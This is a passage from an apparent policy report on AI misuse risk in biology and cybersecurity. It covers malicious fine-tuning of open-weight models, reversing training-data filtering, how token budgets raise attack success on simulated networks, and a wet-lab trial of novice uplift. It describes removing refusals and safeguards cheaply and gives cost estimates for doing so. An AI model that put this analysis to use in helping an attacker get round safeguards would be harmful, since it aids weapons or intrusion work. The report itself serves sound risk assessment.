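Wallace and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could get better results from the model by running it many times. In biology, they had it answer each multiple-choice question repeatedly and took the most common answer. Scores did not improve. Voting can cancel out random errors, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes in most of its attempts.

In cybersecurity an attacker can usually tell when an attempt has worked, so one success among many failures is enough. The team estimated the chance of at least one success in k attempts with this formula:

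P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α accounts for similarity between attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, the model tends to fail in the same way, so extra attempts help less. If p is 10%, reaching a 75% chance of success takes 14 attempts when they are independent, but 174 when α is 0.5.

The team fitted this formula to the model's results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. The figure is an extrapolation and the team calls the method naive, but it shows that how much repeated tries help depends on the target. Someone searching public software for flaws on their own computers can fail 366 times unnoticed, but someone attacking a live system probably can't, because each failure may alert the defenders.

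### METR's review of the study

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods while OpenAI was still preparing it, and published an account in October 2025. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It made one cut at OpenAI's request and says the cut did not change its conclusions.

METR made 17 recommendations, all of which had to be feasible within 14 working days. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, but METR's table shows eight. The review improved the study. For example, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance and, following another of METR's suggestions, used training data with deliberate errors in protocols.

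METR considered six recommendations urgent and rates five of them as implemented. The exception was a request for clear criteria for OpenAI's "High" threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them. Readers can therefore see that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, which OpenAI had placed under the "High" threshold, but they can't tell how close either model was to crossing it.

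The assumed attacker also limits the study's conclusions. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider better-resourced actors, and METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the new weights. Such a company might have no harmful intent. If it published a model with much better biology skills, a novice could download that model as easily as a copy without refusals, without paying for the expensive retraining.

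### What a 2025 comparison is worth now

Every model in the gpt-oss study is now far behind the best open ones. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% on the same test and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

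The conclusion that gpt-oss added little to existing risk is probably even more secure today, because anyone who wants a capable open model now has much better ones to choose from. But it is no longer a good guide to the danger from open models in general. The cyber results are the most outdated, since they reflected weaknesses in planning and tool use that newer models have largely overcome. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued. Like Anthropic, they also warned that small increases in risk can add up.

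The study's method has held up better than its scores. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning. But developers have been slow to follow OpenAI's example. Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests.

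### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Because refusals are easy to remove, some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their training text. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions on that subject but roughly as well as the others on everything else.

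The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, over ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. They also stayed resistant when the team fine-tuned them on unrelated text. The main alternative safeguard quickly stopped working when models were fine-tuned on unrelated text, so a user could disable it by accident.

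O'Brien and colleagues call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount". Anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the real obstacle. The collection they used for the attack contained 24,453 documents, and its makers had spent over $200,000 on it and the related tests. That collection covers only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and a collection of dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

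Another weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the same kind of question. They argue that a person who can find such a passage could read it themselves, so the model would add little. That is reasonable for an expert, but a novice may not understand the passage, and the model's explanation could then help a lot.

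Filtering out only some of the biology in a model's training data may not reduce its ability in biology. OpenAI cut several biology collections in gpt-oss's training data by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this cut, and found no clear difference in biology.

### Newer tests of filtering

Researchers have since found stronger ways to keep knowledge out of language models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model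 trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. The word-level filter was also ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading method of removing knowledge after training.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined document filtering with regular training steps that made the model worse at medicine. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one. A model with about 1 billion parameters needed 20 times as much text as one with document filtering alone. Their smallest model needed only three times as much, so the method may work even better in larger models.

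In absolute terms, though, the attacker needed only 2.09 million tokens, which is about 1.6 million words, or roughly twenty books. Overcoming document filtering alone took 100,000 tokens, the length of a single novel, and overcoming word-level filtering took 230,000. The seven-thousandfold slowdown that Rathi and Radford found describes how slowly a model learns medicine from data with the medicine removed. An attacker will fine-tune the model on medical text, so the slowdown doesn't indicate how much training an attack takes.

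Filtering has held up no better in specialised biology models, which learn from protein or gene sequences instead of ordinary text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left them about as good at other tasks. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost ability and cost at most $79 for the largest model. An attacker would have little trouble finding this data, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

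In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had left a large class of viruses out of its training data. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one high-end chip, the model handled some of the missing viruses about as well as familiar material, even when the fine-tuning data covered only their close relatives. When the data covered only more distant relatives, much longer training helped little or not at all. On the harder task of predicting the effects of mutations, about 29 hours of chip time raised the correlation between predictions and laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still weak but closer to that of a model trained without such filtering.

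### Less hacking data in Kimi K3.1 Pro

These experiments used small models, but Moonshot tried a similar approach on one of the world's strongest open models. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, to avoid extending what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%, according to Constantin.

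The cut doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version still solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3, so it kept most of the improvement. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model an attacker could choose, scored 85.7% on the same test. At least on this measure, K3.1 Pro added nothing to the hacking ability already available.

The modest effect fits what Wallace and colleagues found. If hacking depends largely on general skill at coding, planning and using tools, a developer who improves a model's general skills will also make it better at hacking, even without training it on hacking data. A body of factual knowledge is easier to remove, because much of it comes from a limited set of documents.

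Moonshot's launch post on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training on top. The cuts therefore presumably affected only this later training and left in place whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The two scores measure the model as Moonshot trained it, and do not show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points.

### Resistance as a cost to the attacker

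Researchers often report resistance as a multiple, such as ten or twenty times that of an earlier method. A multiple alone is not enough to judge a threat, because an attack that takes twenty times as much effort as before may still take very little.

Glarou and Jaggi's result shows that an attack can require twenty times more training and still be quick and inexpensive. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 1.03 billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. At the speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume, this takes about 40 seconds on one high-end chip and costs four cents. Filtering alone would have delayed the attacker by two seconds. A larger model would cost more to attack, and a real attacker would also pay for failed attempts, but the factor of twenty doesn't reflect either expense.

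The table below shows the cost of four of the attacks, counting only computing power. The figures for Glarou and Jaggi and for Wei and colleagues use a price of $4 per chip-hour, taken from Maiwald and colleagues. The estimate by Maiwald and colleagues for the attack by O'Brien and colleagues assumes $5 per chip-hour for a newer chip.

| Test | Model | Fine-tuning | Computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
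| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion parameters | About 300 million tokens | About $50 | Filtered model resistant up to this point |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Language, 1 billion parameters | 2.09 million tokens | About $0.04 | Back to the unfiltered level on medical text |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 3 billion parameters | 12 to 20 chip-hours | $47 to $79 | Back to the unfiltered level on viral proteins |
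| Wei and colleagues | Genetic, 7 billion parameters | 0.7 to 29 chip-hours | $3 to $116 | Partial recovery |

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. Computing power is therefore no obstacle even to an individual with a modest income, but data and skill might be. The $200,000 collection costs more than two thousand times as much as the computing power to train on it.

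A useful measure of resistance would therefore list the money, data, skill and time an attack requires and compare them with what a particular actor has. The radicalised microbiologist described earlier could afford $79 and would know which data mattered, but would struggle with the training. The group of five criminals could handle the training but would struggle to choose the data. A safeguard that only raises the computing cost from $5 to $80 would not stop either actor.

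Once someone has restored the knowledge missing from a model and published the new weights, others need only download them, as with the thousands of models whose refusals have been removed. A safeguard can keep dangerous knowledge from novices only if undoing it takes more time and money than anyone willing to share the result would spend.

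## What computing power adds when a model is used

An actor can get more out of a model by paying to run it longer, even without changing its weights. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, and researchers usually count it in tokens. A short chat uses a few thousand tokens, while a model that works on its own for hours, running commands and reading the results, can use a hundred million.

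### Ways to spend it

An actor can use extra tokens for one longer attempt, in which the model reasons for longer, tries things out and fixes its mistakes. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs it periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary and continues from there. The actor can also use extra tokens to run several separate attempts at the same job, or many agents (copies of a model that act on their own) that share the work. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's strongest public model can coordinate more than a thousand agents. Some of the tokens can be used to check the work, for instance by running the code a model has written or having a second model grade the first one's answers.

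When each step of a task builds on the last, one long attempt often uses tokens better than several short ones. On programming-contest problems, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that a model scored about 0.49 when it kept improving its answer and 0.45 when it wrote separate answers, using 160,000 tokens in each case. Separate answers arrive sooner because the model can write them in parallel, so an actor with more money than time might accept the lower score.

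### The chance that at least one attempt works

For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the formula that OpenAI used for gpt-oss simplifies to:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success and fifty give 92%. At $10 an attempt, fifty cost $500. A model with this success rate may look harmless in a test that allows one attempt, but on these assumptions someone with a few hundred dollars could expect it to succeed at least once.

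The formula gives the wrong answer if the attempts are not independent. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on one target in ten and never on the other nine. Its average success rate is still 5%, but fifty attempts at a random target now have only about a 10% chance of success. OpenAI already allowed for some similarity between attempts when it estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge.

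Repeated attempts are also of little use to someone who can't tell which one worked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. It tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

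| Test | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.501 | 0.784 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard short-answer questions) | 0.417 | 0.606 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 0.657 | 0.720 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 0.625 | 0.653 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 0.673 | 0.701 |

Allowing ten attempts helped most on two tests where the model has no tools and nothing in the task shows whether an answer is right. Only a user who could pick the right answer out of ten would get those gains. Ten attempts added little on the other three tests, where a program can check the result. Some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

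McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much it helps a model to learn whether its answers are right. Letting the model submit further answers raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 9.3 percentage points without feedback, and by 25.2 points when the model was told after each submission whether it was correct. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates what a real user would get, because a question counted as solved if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one, as models often did on HealthBench.

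Automatic checking helps only if the checker makes few mistakes. If one attempt in 200 is right and the checker wrongly approves 5% of the others, it will approve about ten wrong answers along with the right one. The grader that McFadyen and colleagues used on Humanity's Last Exam wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect submissions. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would still accept at least one of 100 wrong submissions about 5% of the time. But this grader could compare submissions with the correct answers, which an attacker's checker would not have.

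Failed attempts can have a cost of their own, too. Let d be the chance that a failure alerts a defender, who then shuts the attacker out. However many attempts the attacker can afford, the chance of ever succeeding cannot exceed:

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

If p is 5% and d is 20%, the limit is 21%, and no amount of money spent on further attempts will raise it.

### Scores at rising budgets

The clearest evidence on large budgets comes from a simulated company network that AISI calls The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes tests in which each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. The next best model,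 Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the token limit.

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that AISI tested could finish the network The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have shown every model failing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and was the first model to finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten.

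These networks had no active defenders, the models started with access, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for them. In the terms used above, d was zero, which is the best case for an attacker who relies on repeated attempts or long runs.

AISI also uses a set of shorter cyber tasks to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. The first two rows below give time horizons. The others give average gains across the six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, measured from the largest budget that published evaluations typically allow.

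| Test | Smaller budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, leading models | 2.5 million | 50 million | About 2 hours to about 14 hours |
| Cyber tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million | 50 million | About 40 minutes to about 4 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | Up 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | Up 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | Up 1.3 points |
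| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | Up 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | Up 0.3 points |

The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. The FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems, and the gains varied widely between models. The two software tests show little gain partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI found that performance on these tests rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

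HealthBench is the real exception, because its usual budget is tiny, yet a budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, as it can by running code or testing an attack. The cyber results therefore may not carry over to biology, where often the only way to find out whether a laboratory plan works is to try it in a laboratory, however many tokens the model uses.

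### Why each gain costs more than the last

In the tests that AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes, every doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. With S for the success rate and B for the budget:

S(B) ≈ a + b × log₂(B)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The 25-fold increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points on average. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

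Average success rises smoothly as the token budget grows, but success on an individual task rises sharply once the budget is large enough. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little between successful runs. A model given fewer tokens nearly always fails, so ten runs that all stop too early will probably all fail. A larger budget raises the average because it lets the model complete longer tasks. As a rough guide, AISI says a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week.

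### What the tokens cost

Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens, and $0.20 per million cached input tokens. A hundred million output tokens therefore cost $4,000, which many individuals could pay.

A 100-million-token run would normally cost much less than that. AISI's budgets count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. If 95 million of the tokens were stored text ($19), 4 million were new input ($32) and 1 million were output ($40), the run would cost $91. AISI's own runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, at the prices of the models it was testing around the end of 2025.

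To account for failed attempts, Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on these tests, proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If three attempts in ten succeed, as with Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, each success costs about $300 when an attempt costs $91, and about $13,300 when an attempt costs $4,000. Giving each attempt more tokens at first lowers the cost per success, because very short attempts rarely succeed. Beyond some point, more tokens raise the cost per success, because they mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

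Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why such bills are growing. Models are taking on larger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them, and the bill for a given job may be rising relative to what a person would charge for it. On The Last Ones, the size of the job is enough to explain the bill. Twenty hours of an expert's time would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour, while 30 million tokens cost at most $1,200 at Fable 5.2's prices. An actor who could never hire the expert may well be able to afford the tokens.

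A customer with $4,000 would not necessarily get the strongest model's help with an attack, because Fable 5.2's safeguards send many requests about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models.

### When money begins to separate actors

A rich actor has little advantage over an ordinary one in a single attempt at a job that would take an expert a day or less. RAND's scale gives an amateur a budget of $1,000, which would pay for about ten runs of 100 million tokens at $91 each. But a job that would take an expert a week needs billions of tokens, at about $910 per billion. The amateur could afford one attempt at best, while a criminal group with $1 million could afford hundreds.

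OpenAI has run agents on a much larger scale. About 10,000 of them spent 88 hours solving a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. The cost depends on how much computing each agent uses. At an assumed $1 per agent-hour, it would be $880,000. At $10, it would be $8.8 million, close to the $10 million that RAND allows for an operation by a leading state institution.

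On these figures, money starts to matter somewhere between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand dollars per project. Using a hundred times as many tokens on one job amounts to 6.6 more doublings, which adds about 36 percentage points to the success rate in AISI's example, and further increases soon reach the 100% ceiling. Spreading the same money over a hundred separate targets gives roughly a hundred times as many successes, if the targets are equally difficult and nobody intervenes. A large budget may therefore increase the number of attacks more than the chance that any one of them works.

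Computing power can make up for a weaker model to some extent. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to perform as well. It adds that this substitution works worst on hard, long tasks, where models with more training gain more from each token. AISI's latest result is consistent with this. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that those two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's best-defended network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

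The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if a model's best performance depends on heavy spending each time someone uses it, then open-weight models and the theft of weights matter somewhat less, because a thief who can't afford to run the model at full strength gets only part of its ability. That argument holds for jobs on the scale of OpenAI's 10,000 agents, but the cost of running a model offers little protection for jobs the size of The Last Ones. RAND estimates that running stolen weights costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so the 100 million tokens for such a job would cost under $500.

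The advantage of having money also shrinks as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that, among tasks the models could solve, newer models needed fewer tokens on four of six tests. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks on every attempt with just 2.5 million tokens each. Less wealthy actors may therefore be able to afford tasks with next year's model that only a rich actor can afford this year.

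### The budget in Anthropic's RNA design test

According to McFadyen and colleagues, tests with low budgets indicate what less-resourced actors could achieve by misusing a model, and tests with high budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could. A low-budget test can therefore be a poor guide to what a well-resourced actor could do. Readers often can't tell which kind of actor a score applies to, because 42 of the 61 published sources that the team checked did not state a token limit.

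One of the tests behind Anthropic's CB-2 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the difficulty of comparing a model's resources with people's. The task was to model and design sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics chip and one million tokens. Outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but objected that the people had received 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model.

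The two sides had similar amounts of time, but time is a poor common measure for people and models. METR (2026) points out that a comparison of their spending needs a single unit, such as dollars. The reviewers priced the million tokens at $50, which is what Anthropic charged for that much output from Fable 5.1, and put the pay of suitable specialists at $150 to $250 an hour:

- Lowest human cost: 2 hours × $150 = $300, or 6 times the model's $50
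- Highest human cost: 3 hours × $250 = $750, or 15 times the model's $50

The calculation gives a range of 6 to 15, somewhat above the reviewers' 2 to 10, possibly because three hours was a maximum. Someone paid $150 an hour who finished in 40 minutes would have cost $100, twice the model's budget. The graphics chip explains little of the difference, since two hours at the $4 an hour assumed earlier would add only $8. If the million tokens included text that the model read, they cost less than $50 and the calculated range should be even higher.

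Equal spending would make the comparison with specialists fairer, but it would not show what a well-funded team could achieve with the model. At $50 per million tokens, a team with $10,000 could give the model 200 million tokens, two hundred times Anthropic's allowance. Nobody can infer from the score at one million tokens how much the extra tokens would add. They might help as much as on FrontierMath, where ten times the usual budget added nearly 12 points, or as little as on HealthBench, where a far larger increase added almost nothing. The reviewers therefore asked Anthropic to raise the allowance, publish scores at several budgets, or explain why one million tokens was enough.

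## What a laboratory and practical skill add

An actor with a large token budget can produce plans, designs and analysis, but someone still has to physically make a biological or chemical weapon. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models answered written laboratory questions about as well as specialists working quickly. When other researchers put novices with similar models in a real laboratory for eight weeks, only about one in twenty completed the main sequence of tasks.

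### Four parts of laboratory access

An actor with full laboratory access has premises, equipment, materials, practical skill, and the chance to test something and try again. Many actors have only some of these, such as a student who can use a laboratory but has little skill, or a skilled retired technician with nowhere to work.

| Part | What a model's written answers can do | What they cannot do |
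|---|---|---|
| Premises and equipment | List what a task requires and explain how to use a machine | Provide the room or the machine |
| Materials | Identify what to order | Supply it |
| Practised hands | Describe a movement and comment on a photograph of the result | Give the user practice |
| Testing and repeating | Interpret a result and suggest what to change | Produce the result |

A model can therefore replace much of a textbook and some of what a supervisor does, but it cannot replace anything an actor has to buy, build or practise.

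A model can give wrong instructions for using equipment when it lacks accurate information about what a laboratory has. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem during preparations for a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. A version of ChatGPT with audio and video often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to OpenAI's o1, which answered in text, seemed to solve the problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

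Models are so far only moderately good at deciding what to try after a failure, though they might one day replace a supervisor in this role. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked each agent to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The criteria are based on what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but equally sensible choice.

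The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often knew enough to choose better. An experienced user can give such a hint, but a novice usually can't.

Real laboratory results are also messier than those in many tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that existing tests often use images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A novice troubleshooting at the bench can show the model only these messier results.

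### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest test of novices in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the eight-week trial near Boston from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods, but most were undergraduates and half studied biological sciences, so they were better prepared than most members of the public.

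Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Everyone worked in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total.

The five tasks together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (cloning), and getting cells to produce a harmless virus (virus production). The fifth was measuring genetic material. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The scientists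 who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
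| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Active Site chose the outcome in the table's last row as its main outcome before the trial began. Four people with models and five without achieved it. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the low rates in the table, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

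### Signs of a smaller benefit

Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, so that the results on each task informed the estimates for the others. They estimated that participants with language models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86%.

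The same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, although the observed ratio was below 1. It treats the difference between four people and five as mostly chance and gives more weight to the results of the separate tasks. That is reasonable, but the researchers added this analysis after the fact, and it assumes that help with one task is evidence of help with another, which the cloning result suggests isn't always true.

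The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where participants with models succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Their success rate was 69%, against 55% for those without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% against 63%. Excluding the others after random assignment could bias this comparison, but probably only slightly, because the two groups lost almost equal numbers (13 and 12).

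The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, all except the last step of cloning. This suggests that the models helped people to start and keep going, but the 21 results are not independent, because a group in which more people start a task will tend to be ahead at every later step. The researchers suggest that people who get further in eight weeks may be more likely to finish eventually, but the trial ended too early to test this.

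Success was also concentrated in a few people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so anyone who completed both cloning and virus production had completed the core sequence. If success at those two tasks were independent, about 3% of the group with models (16% × 18%) and 2% of the internet group (18% × 12%) would have completed both. In fact, 5.2% and 6.6% did.

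The average novice's performance is therefore a poor guide to the best novice's. At an overall success rate of 6%, if ten novices like these worked separately, each with access to a laboratory, there would be a 46% chance that at least one could complete the sequence.

### How participants used the models

Participants with models averaged 23 prompts a day, but both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Watching someone handle cells probably teaches more than reading about it. The model group's opinion of the models fell during the trial, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

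Poor use of the models may explain part of the result. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way for a novice to describe a problem. But participants who used models more did not do clearly better at cell culture. Heavier use raised the estimated odds of success by a factor of 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. That estimate is too imprecise to contradict the UK AI Security Institute's finding, described earlier, that novices who used a model more were more likely to succeed.

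### What forecasters expected

Most experts had expected the models to help much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the success rates before the results were known. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

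| Forecasters | Median forecast with models | Median forecast, internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard it is to begin without a teacher, though there were only 17 of them, so the difference from the other forecasters could be due to chance.

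The forecasters predicted that the chance of success would rise from 12% to 27%. The trial's results are inconsistent with that gain of 15 percentage points, since by a standard calculation the largest gain compatible with the data is about seven points. But the predicted ratio, 2.25, is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters' clearest mistake was underestimating how difficult the tasks were for a novice with either kind of help.

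After learning the result, the median forecaster slightly lowered the probability of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 30 did not change their estimates. When forecasters imagined a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded in the laboratory with models and 5% without, their median rose to 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%.

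### Both groups were given a laboratory

The trial measured how much models help people who already have a laboratory. Active Site supplied the room, the machines, the materials and the opportunity to repeat failed work, and left out the tasks of obtaining materials and setting up premises. For an actor who starts with none of these:

P(success) = P(getting a laboratory and materials) × P(success once there)

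The trial provides evidence only about the second factor. Suppose a model raises that factor from 6.6% to 8.7%, in line with the pooled ratio of 1.32. A student who already has access to a suitable laboratory gains 2.1 percentage points. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of getting access gains only 0.2 points, unless the model also improves that chance. It might, for example by explaining what a modest laboratory requires, but nobody measured this.

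Other features of the trial made the work easier or harder than a real project. Participants attempted the tasks separately instead of making one product from beginning to end, and the cloning task was simpler than real cloning often is. But they could not ask anyone for advice or study outside the sessions, and they had to stop after eight weeks, restrictions that a determined person might not face. The result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a novice could do with the models of 2025.

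### How much of the failure was bad advice

At first, poor manual skill seemed to explain the low success rate in cloning. Of the 77 participants with models, 60 requested materials, and Active Site judged that 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so the other 44 had apparently failed in the lab work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this with a team from SecureBio and RAND. They read participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. The team counted participants again by what each had used in their last attempt.

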